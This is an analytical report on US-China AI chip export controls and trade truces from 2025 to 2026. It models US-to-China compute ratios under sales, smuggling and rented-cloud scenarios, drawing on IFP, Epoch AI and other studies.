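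By September, despite the US concession on H20 licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile. A planner who assumed in July that the licences would lead to sales would have been wrong within weeks.

### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

American and Chinese officials met in Madrid in mid-September 2025 and announced a framework agreement on TikTok. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks for Washington, described what China had gained as "the promise of things that won't happen", according to a ChinaFile contributor. The US had agreed not to take certain actions, but neither government published a list of them.

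Two weeks later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. China's commerce ministry promised to take necessary measures, and on 9 October it responded with rare-earth controls that covered goods made outside China. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. He met Xi in Busan on 30 October, and neither the tariff nor the software controls took effect.

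Under the truce, each side mostly suspended its most recent controls. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule but kept its chip controls from 2022 and 2023. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept its general licensing system. China also still prohibits exports of these minerals to US military users, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. A "full de-escalation" scenario would need to go well beyond anything the two governments have done since 2025.

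### The H200 opening and the small number of chips shipped

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and BIS put the policy into a rule in January 2026. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told members of Congress on 2 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and Teter joined a call to tell US agencies what the Chinese companies thought. This account comes from a House committee's summary of closed-door testimony, which The Straits Times covers in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is not clear whether the department made any changes in response.

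Licences followed, but few chips were shipped. In May, about 10 Chinese firms had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also covers the hearing.

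The committee later published licence figures showing that Chinese companies had sought 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the department had approved 879,000, or about 26 percent. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have military backing in China, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

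Although 879,000 chips had been approved, very few had shipped by mid-July, so the number of licences cannot have been what held sales down. Beijing's guidance to buyers, the conditions attached to the licences or ordinary delivery delays could explain the gap. In a statement quoted by Arora in *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, Nvidia blamed nobody directly. It described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" and said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. A small official total can therefore include sales that the rule was meant to prevent, or omit them.

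Washington was also easing pressure without changing its rules. According to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, by July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported in June that officials had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies they had flagged as security risks. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list mattered too. Four months before the remote access rule appeared, he also told the committee that more regulation of chips and AI was coming.

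### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Chinese buyers pledged to order Boeing aircraft. Six months later, on 24 November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets as part of that pledge. It was the largest order by a Chinese airline since 2017.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more, though most of it was temporary or unfinished. On 23 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he wanted to see whether the two sides could reach "a bigger deal" but did not promise one by January. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) describes the extension as giving businesses important but short-lived clarity.

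The leaders also agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods and to start a dialogue on AI, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). The AI talks were to cover a channel for reporting serious incidents. Chip controls were formally outside both agreements. American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation, although the stay on the Affiliates Rule resulted from a negotiation.

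### November 2026

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. About two-thirds of voters in an Associated Press poll thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, according to The Korea Times' *US plans to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others* (2026). The truce ran on schedule for the first few days after the election. BIS extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule, China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls, and a new bilateral Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

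Huang resigned over the weekend of 14 and 15 November. He had admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities have been investigating since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. US officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. Technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion of market value on Monday 16 November.

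BIS released the remote access rule that same Monday, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Bessent had pushed for it for months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also wanted a tougher line, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees chip policy, wanted a less restrictive one. Trump's efforts to win over Xi had delayed the rule. Bessent said on television that the Commerce Department "has the pen", hinting that Lutnick was to blame for the delay.

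The Treasury secretary, who was negotiating the truce, was also the main advocate of the chip rule, while the department that issues chip licences resisted it. This split doesn't fit the usual assumption that security officials want controls and economic officials want trade. Trump did not publicly take a side. Asked about the disagreement on 16 November, he said there were "two different views", one of which was not to insult China, and that neither was right or wrong.

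China's commerce ministry responded the next day, expressing "strong dissatisfaction" and threatening countermeasures if the US persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit.

Xi met Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and Xi called for managing disagreements so that they would not escalate, according to NDTV. Little else was in writing. China's account of the meeting did not include chips, and Washington had not published its own when reporters wrote their stories. The two sides gave no start date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts they had announced in September. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, wondered in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* how they could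 discuss a larger agreement when they had not carried out this small one.

Trump told Fox News that the US might, in two or three years, allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. US media reported that he had also put off tougher chip limits. The House committee published its licence figures on the day of the summit, on the orders of its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. Pressure for stricter controls therefore doesn't depend on the Democrats taking over in January.

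Bessent told CNBC after the trip that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Within a week, he had gone from demanding a rule to saying no more restrictions were needed. Eight days after that interview appeared, Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council raised the possibility of tighter controls. Chinese officials have trouble working out who speaks for Washington. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that different US agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was waiting patiently while they decided.

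Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied for his return. The next day China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, three days before the pause was due to expire, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. The extension is the best evidence that Beijing wanted to keep the truce that month, because it could have retaliated by letting the ban return automatically.

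Observers disagree about how the two events were related, and the timing alone cannot settle the question. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China. He thought Beijing had probably planned the extension earlier but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University did not see the extension as a reward for Huang. He thought China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while holding on to what he called a "re-escalation switch". Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, also argues that Huang's return was not a concession to Beijing.

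On 25 November Greer's office proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, which it accuses of producing more than the market needs. China would face 20 percent on top of the roughly 25 percent that remains from Trump's first term. The tariffs are meant to replace revenue lost when the Supreme Court struck down the earlier ones in February. Business Standard's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including India and China* reports that the Americans don't expect retaliation. A US official explained that the new rate stays within the truce's 20 percent cap on tariffs from Trump's second term and spares the $30 billion of goods covered by the September agreement. But China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) notes that Greer's office called 20 percent an "agreement rate" that could rise depending on the negotiations. Public comments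 and a hearing could push the start into January, around when the truce expires.

China's commerce ministry answered on 26 November that it reserved the right to take necessary measures. On 30 November it announced licence requirements for exports of some advanced robots, starting on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, a Bloomberg report, described the step as tit-for-tat for US restrictions on foreign-made robots in July. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives only the official reasons, military uses and non-proliferation, and adds that Beijing notified its partners beforehand. Neither report describes the robot controls as a declared countermeasure to the remote access rule.

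By 2 December, Congress had questioned Huang for 11 hours. He acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had not known. According to *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026), a Republican senator is now demanding letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia.

### Who broke which understanding?

American and Chinese officials each say the other side is failing to keep its word. The American complaint in 2026 is mostly about purchases. In September Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods. US officials repeated the complaint before the Shenzhen summit. Guo replied that China had been buying more and wanted lower tariffs on its consumer goods before committing to further purchases.

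China objects to new restrictions. Its commerce ministry says the remote access rule runs counter to the understandings between the two leaders. In the state newspaper Global Times, Yin and Chu (2026, *US tariff plan targeting China, other economies risks offsetting trade negotiation gains*) cite Chinese experts who make a similar argument about the tariff plan and warn that it could revive old grievances.

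On the narrowest reading, Washington has kept its bargain over the Affiliates Rule, because the stay is still in place and the remote access rule is a different measure. But Chinese officials had reason to expect more. If the promise in Madrid was that certain things wouldn't happen, any significant new control could look like a breach, whatever its legal form. American officials can answer that they never made chip controls part of the negotiations. Outsiders can't judge between these positions because the two governments issue separate accounts of their meetings and haven't published a full joint text.

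An American action can comply with every published term of the truce and still provoke Chinese retaliation, as the Affiliates Rule did in 2025. Scenarios in which China retaliates only after a clear American violation would miss such cases.

### Patterns in the record

Since the Geneva truce of May 2025, both governments have continued to tighten controls while talking. The table lists seven such moves since then: the software restrictions, the Affiliates Rule, China's October controls, each side's robot restrictions, the remote access rule and the proposed tariff. Five of the seven came within 30 days of a meeting between Trump and Xi. Days that close to a meeting make up only about two-fifths of the time since Geneva, so the moves look somewhat concentrated around summits. But seven moves is a small sample and some were responses to others, so a planner shouldn't put much weight on this.

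Chinese replies have slowed since the Busan truce. In December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025, Beijing answered American measures with controls of its own in one, two and nine days. After the remote access rule, it issued a threat in one day but had announced no countermeasure aimed at the rule 16 days later. Xi may want stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, or, as Zhou suggested, Chinese officials may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Either way, a planner who used the old reply times would expect retaliation too soon. The delay could end quickly if BIS started refusing licences for data centres in Malaysia.

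Trump did not carry out his October 2025 threat of a 100 percent tariff, but China did take the necessary measures it promised after the Affiliates Rule. The threats of November 2026 remain open. Two resolved cases are far too few to calculate how often threats are carried out. The wording of a threat doesn't help much in predicting the outcome either, since China's commerce ministry used similar language before the rare-earth controls of October 2025 and after the tariff proposal.

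No truce or suspension has lapsed at its deadline. The two governments extended the Geneva tariff truce for 90 days in August 2025, replaced it with the one-year Busan truce that autumn, and extended that by two months in September 2026. The November 2026 extensions of the Affiliates Rule suspension, the rare-earth pause and the minerals pause all followed from the September decision, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. The legal texts tend to come out shortly before the deadline. BIS filed its extension four days before and China announced the minerals extension three days before, although Bessent had announced the underlying deal 48 days ahead. A planner could therefore infer very little about January from the lack of an extension in December.

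American chip restrictions introduced since 2025 have been short-lived so far. Washington reversed the H20 requirement after 96 days, the software restrictions after about six weeks and the Affiliates Rule after 41 days. The remote access rule will pass 96 days in late February 2027. It may last longer because the Treasury secretary wanted it and members of both parties in Congress are demanding stricter controls.

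Domestic politics explains the timing of several of these moves better than diplomacy does. A court ruling removed the tariffs in February, and the government spent much of the year rebuilding them under other laws. The remote access rule had been under discussion for months, but BIS issued it only after an election defeat and a scandal at Nvidia. Legislation can also bring surprises. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably treat it as a red line.

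The new Congress meets in early January, about a week before the truce expires. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, expects more tit-for-tat from then on, with China falling back on rare earths. Trump and Xi plan to meet once more before that, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

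## How much computing power does each scenario give each side?

To compare scenarios, a planner has to convert each one into a number of chips, because "China can buy H200s again" could mean 50,000 chips or 3 million. The most complete public example of this is *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which covers nine scenarios for 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tight controls, published it five days before Trump and Xi met in Busan.

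The chip was the B30A, a cut-down model from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to press reports, it had half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. IFP argued that the lower performance would barely slow a Chinese developer, who could link twice as many chips. It estimated that a B30A cluster would cost roughly 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, mostly because of extra networking and servers. Trump decided that autumn not to allow B30A sales to China, but the method works for any chip.

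### How the ratio is calculated

IFP counts chips in B300-equivalents and needs three fixed inputs.

- **US output, P.** Nvidia's revenue and chip prices imply that it made 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total stock of its AI chips to 3.34 million. IFP assumes that this stock will grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which takes another 4.34 million. Nvidia uses about 63 percent of the packaging capacity that nearly all US AI chips depend on, so IFP divides 4.34 million by 0.63 and gets 6.89 million for all US designers.
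- **Chinese output, D.** IFP averages two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. It then adds half as much again for other Chinese designers, for a total of 167,000.
- **The US share.** American firms get 75 percent of the US-designed chips that don't go to China, and firms in other countries get the rest.

The remaining quantity is s, the number of US-designed chips sold or smuggled to China. Its effect depends on whether factories can make more. If they are already at full capacity, each chip that goes to China is one that other buyers lose, and supply is fixed, or inelastic:

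compute ratio = 0.75 × (P − s) ÷ (D + s)

If factories can make extra chips for China, supply expands, or is elastic, and the American total stays the same:

compute ratio = 0.75 × P ÷ (D + s)

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024. IFP calculates that this was 4 percent of US output that year, and its smuggling scenario applies the same share to 2026, so s is 276,000. With fixed supply, American firms get 75 percent of 6.61 million, or 4.96 million. Chinese firms get 167,000 plus 276,000, or 443,000, so the American total is 11.2 times the Chinese total.

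| Scenario for 2026 | Chips reaching China (million B300-equivalents) | Ratio, fixed supply | Ratio, expanding supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, 4 percent of US output smuggled | 0.28 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| "Conservative": 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| "Baseline": 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| "Aggressive": 45 percent of all US planned output | 3.10 | China leads by 1.1 | 1.6 |

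One figure in the study needs correcting. IFP describes the aggressive, expanding-supply scenario as China buying 31 percent of the chips that US firms had planned to make, which would give a ratio of 2.2. The published ratio of 1.6 follows only if China buys the equivalent of 45 percent of planned production. The 31 percent is China's share after production expands, since 45 extra chips for every 100 planned make up 31 percent of the new total.

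The scenario labels can also mislead. The 26 percent in the conservative case is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The baseline uses 45 percent, on the assumption that Chinese firms stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several equipment suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. Under any of the four conventions for a base case, a planner would struggle to justify 45 percent as the starting point in December 2026, when Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

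Whether chip supply is fixed matters little at low volumes. It changes the ratio by half a point in the smuggling scenario but determines which country is ahead in the aggressive scenario. Supply can be effectively fixed even when factories could make more chips. Chinese companies that rented computing power from American cloud providers might buy their own chips instead, so the providers would need fewer. IFP also counts this case as inelastic.

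### Which input matters in which scenario

Under a strict ban, the ratio depends mostly on Chinese output, the least certain of the inputs. If the planner used only the SemiAnalysis forecast for Huawei, the ratio would be 56 instead of 31, and with only Bloomberg's it would be 22. If China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output, the choice of forecast barely matters, because the ratio is 2.5 with SemiAnalysis's and 2.4 with Bloomberg's. Better intelligence on Huawei's factories would therefore do little to improve the estimate for a scenario with large sales.

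The first chips to arrive also reduce the ratio the most. Smuggling 276,000 B300-equivalents cuts it from 31 to 11. If China already had 2 million, another 276,000 would cut it only from about 2.4 to 2.1.

The formulas can also be used to calculate how many chips a target ratio allows. For the official who wants a ratio of at least four, sales plus smuggling can't exceed 1.12 million B300-equivalents if supply expands, or 0.95 million if it is fixed. The 3.4 million H200-class chips that Chinese companies have applied for equal about 0.9 million B300-equivalents. On IFP's inputs, those sales alone would leave the ratio above four, but adding IFP's 4 percent smuggling would bring it below four even if supply expanded.

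### Why the ratios should not be averaged

Suppose a planner thinks two outcomes for 2026 are equally likely. Either no US chips reach China, or 1.95 million B300-equivalents do and supply expands to make them. The ratio of US to Chinese computing power is 31 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. At average sales of 0.975 million, the ratio is about 4.5. Averaging the two ratios instead gives nearly 17, which makes the American lead look much larger.

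The two answers differ because the ratio has Chinese compute in the denominator. When Chinese compute is close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous and dominates the average. Dividing Chinese compute by American compute instead removes the problem in this example. Chinese firms get 3 percent as much compute as American firms in one outcome and 41 percent in the other, which averages 22 percent, equivalent to an American-to-Chinese ratio of 4.5. This is exact only because the American total is the same in both outcomes. The general method is to average each side's chips separately, then divide.

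Even the correct average ratio, 4.5, would mislead the official whose pass mark is four, because the policy in this example fails half the time. For a stress test, the planner should report the ratio in each scenario and use the average only for questions such as how much electricity China's data centres will need.

### The H200 study

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) appeared on 7 December, the day before Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell, and the H200 is the best Hopper chip. IFP kept its nine scenarios but changed the assumptions. An H200 cluster gives about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as a B300 cluster, so the same Chinese spending buys less compute. IFP also assumed smaller Chinese subsidies, of up to $15 billion, and some continued smuggling of Blackwells, which would still be illegal to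 export to China.

It also had to change how it counted computing power. AI chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculation faster but less precise. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses, multiplies a chip's speed in each format by the number of bits and takes the highest result. A B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, but only about 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which would give 40,000. The H200 can't calculate in 4 bits. One B300 therefore equals 3.8 H200s by TPP, but only about 2.5 for a developer working in 8 bits.

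Industry experts told IFP that developers were not yet using Blackwell's 4-bit speed to train models. Measuring computing power at 8 bits lowers the US-to-China ratio in the scenario with no exports or smuggling from 31 to 21. If American firms learn to use 4-bit calculation fully, the chips that make up about 70 percent of their computing power would count triple, and the ratio would rise to 49. Chinese firms would gain much less, because neither H200s nor the Huawei chips IFP considered can do 4-bit calculation.

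With unlimited H200 sales, the American advantage falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 on the 8-bit count, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 on the 4-bit count. IFP at one point mistakenly links the lower range to heavy 4-bit use, and its summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. These discrepancies are small compared with the effect of the number format, since the same chip sales produce ratios more than 50% higher on the 4-bit count than on the 8-bit count.

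Nvidia's marketing suggests a much larger gap, advertising Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. IFP divides this by 2 because few developers use 4-bit calculation, by 3.5 because H200s could be networked better than they were in Nvidia's comparison, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper, which leaves an advantage of 1.7 times. Dividing by 3.5 is the least certain step because it assumes a networking product that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Experts told IFP that without that product, running a typical large model on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much.

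The fixed-supply formula also overstates the US position when China buys H200s, because a silicon wafer yields more compute as Blackwells than as H200s. If factories switch wafers from Blackwells to H200s, American buyers and their partners lose more compute than China gains.

### The case for alarm and the case for calm

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares two companies instead of two countries. It includes one Huawei case at the high end of public estimates and another with twice as many chips.

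| Chips produced (million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei, median case | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei, high case | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |

Huawei's share shrinks even as its output doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire concludes that Huawei is no reason to loosen controls. He estimates that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

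By IFP's formula, 3 million H200s equal about 0.79 million B300-equivalents, and the ratio would be 5.4 with expanding supply. China's compute for the year would be nearly six times what it would have been without the sales, but the official who requires a ratio of at least four would still be satisfied. McGuire's measure, the years of domestic production that China gains, reflects a change that is not visible in the ratio. It suits an official who cares about what Chinese firms can build, regardless of what American firms have.

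Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepted that selling China millions of H200s would risk upending the AI race, but expected far fewer to be sold. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips in each licence and revoke it at will, so officials could release chips slowly and ask for something in return each time. They had done this in the Middle East. Trump promised deals there for millions of chips in May 2025, and the first approvals, six months later, covered 35,000.

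He also argued that a flow in the low hundreds of thousands would mostly replace chips that Chinese developers would have smuggled in or rented abroad. Adding 200,000 H200s to IFP's smuggling scenario lowers the ratio from 11.7 to 10.4 if they are all extra, but leaves it at 11.7 if they all replace smuggled chips. A planner who adds licensed sales to an unchanged smuggling estimate is assuming no replacement and should say so.

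McGuire and Phillips-Robins disagree about volume. The department later approved 879,000 H200-class chips, about four times the "couple hundred thousand" that Phillips-Robins had treated as safe, but few of them arrived.

### The newest figures

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Epoch converts these into H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, counting an H100 or H200 as one and a B300 as about 2.5. On that scale, Nvidia produces 23 million and Huawei 880,000. Huawei's share is under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. Huawei's estimated compute output for the year is about the same as that of the 879,000 H200-class chips Washington had already approved by May.

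Memory limits Huawei more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and Chinese firms are only beginning to make it. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. Extending Huawei's recent growth in a straight line into 2027 would therefore probably overestimate D, unless smugglers bring in more memory.

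Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records for one route also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI notes that its estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each falls within the others' ranges. IFP's 4 percent for 2026 alone is larger than Epoch AI's median for all the years through 2025, so the smuggling scenario in the 2025 study now looks severe, though smuggling could still grow enough to match it.

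IFP's formula puts Nvidia's share of US output at 63 percent. If that share still holds, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents imply 36.5 million for all US designers. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese output, which implies 1.1 million for China as a whole. Nobody has published a good figure for smuggling in 2026, so the table uses 660,000, on the assumption that smuggling this year equals the total from all earlier years.

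| Scenario for 2026, newest inputs | US-designed chips reaching China (million H100-equivalents) | Ratio, fixed supply | Ratio, expanding supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Smuggling only | 0.66 | 15 | 16 |
| Smuggling, and all approved H200-class chips delivered | 1.54 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Smuggling, and all 3.4 million requested chips delivered | 4.06 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

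The smuggling-only row is closest to what has happened, since few licensed chips have arrived. The last row was below four with IFP's old inputs and is now above four because estimates of American output have risen a great deal. The new figures still assume that Nvidia makes 63 percent of US compute. If its share is now 75 percent, the first row drops from 25 to 21.

IFP's other assumption, that American firms get 75 percent of the chips outside China, looks roughly right. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which gives the US 80 percent of the compute outside China. Epoch also finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

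### Rented compute

Both formulas assign a chip to the country whose firms acquire it, so a chip that Microsoft owns and rents to a Chinese developer counts as American compute even though the Chinese developer uses it. The remote access rule targets this kind of use.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) gives only a range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Providers don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because the government can't otherwise tell how Chinese firms get around its controls.

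The bounds describe chips in use rather than a year's purchases, so they should be compared with the total stock. American cloud companies held about 16 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that there were about 2 million inside China at the end of 2025, a ratio of eight to one. At the lower bound, moving 670,000 from the American side to the Chinese side would reduce the ratio to 5.7 to one. At the upper bound, moving 9 million would put China ahead by about 1.6 to one.

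The upper bound shows only what is possible, and Chinese firms are very unlikely to be renting more than half of what American cloud companies own. But the range is wide enough that rented compute could matter more than any licensing decision in the tables above. A planner who leaves out rented compute should describe the result as a ratio of chips owned. An official who relies on that ratio should ask what share of remote-access licences BIS expects to approve.

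### Blackwell sales as an upside path

CNA reports that Trump suggested in a November interview that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That points to late 2028 or 2029. No rule or timetable followed the interview, so these sales belong in a chipmaker's upside scenario, not in its figures for 2027.

The effect on compute depends on whether Washington would cap sales at a number of chips or a share of output. For 2028, Epoch AI projects nearly 100 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and about 1 million from Huawei, if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. If 75 percent of Nvidia's output went to American firms, the US would have about 75 times as much compute as China, counting only these two companies' chips. Selling China 2 million B300s would multiply Chinese compute by six and still leave the US with about 12 times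 as much. In IFP's model, the same sale in 2026 would have reduced the ratio to 2.4.

If China instead bought a quarter as much compute as Nvidia had planned to make, the ratio in 2028 would fall to about 3, even with expanding supply. The 50 percent cap on H200-class sales is tied to American shipments, so a Blackwell policy copied from it could allow very large volumes. Beijing may want the chips less by then. Epoch expects Huawei to release the Ascend 970, its first chip with peak performance close to an early Blackwell's, in late 2028, although Huawei won't be able to make nearly as many chips as Nvidia.

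### How far to trust the numbers

Chinese manufacturing yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are one source of uncertainty. IFP cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend chips, assumes 12.5 percent, and calculates that the US and its partners have 170 to 180 times China's effective capacity for making advanced processors. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, cites a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the yield on Huawei's production line had already risen from 20 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, the advantage IFP calculates would fall to about 55 times.

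This error would not carry over directly into the compute ratio, because IFP's D comes from analysts' forecasts of finished chips, and when memory is scarce, extra working processors can't be made into finished chips. Yields will matter more towards 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Past output figures are also uncertain, because investigators who took Huawei's chips apart found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Sales of Ascend chips are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make on their own.

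Chinese purchase limits could matter more. IFP expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink, and McGuire thought Beijing's refusal to admit the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But in 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero and that Beijing was pushing domestic vendors to cover up to 80 percent of demand. If Beijing enforced 80 percent as a strict quota, measured in compute, legal imports could be no more than a quarter of Chinese output. With D at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, that is about 275,000 H200s a year, however many licences BIS issued. The large-sales scenarios therefore require a policy change in Beijing as well as in Washington, and a planner should give them a lower probability than they would based on the licence figures alone.

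The hardest question is whether a ratio of chips measures AI capability. IFP argues that a country with more compute can support more competing developers. Chinese developers often say a shortage of chips is their main constraint, which suggests that compute matters but doesn't show that a ratio of ten gives twice the advantage of a ratio of five.

Chips with the same paper performance also do different amounts of useful work. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although McGuire puts its paper performance at about 80 percent. If the same gap applied to all Chinese chips, the no-sales ratio of 25 would rise to about 33. However, Huawei is less far behind in memory bandwidth, which often matters more than processing speed when a developer runs a finished model. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch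 AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at nearly 200 times Huawei's by processing speed and 71 times by memory bandwidth.

Better methods can also make up for some missing hardware. DeepSeek offered its R1 model in early 2025 at about 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's comparable o1. Rhodium's analysts argue that such savings don't remove the need for compute, because developers elsewhere adopt the same methods and use the savings to build larger models. This is probably right about the leading models, but it applies less to a Chinese company or army unit that only needs a model as good as last year's best.

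National totals also don't show who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If all 879,000 approved H200-class chips had arrived and Beijing had given them to a single developer, that developer would have had about half of OpenAI's compute, in a year when the US-to-China compute ratio was about ten to one. The licences were spread over many buyers, and pooling the chips would have been difficult, but a government that is behind on total compute has a strong reason to concentrate its chips.

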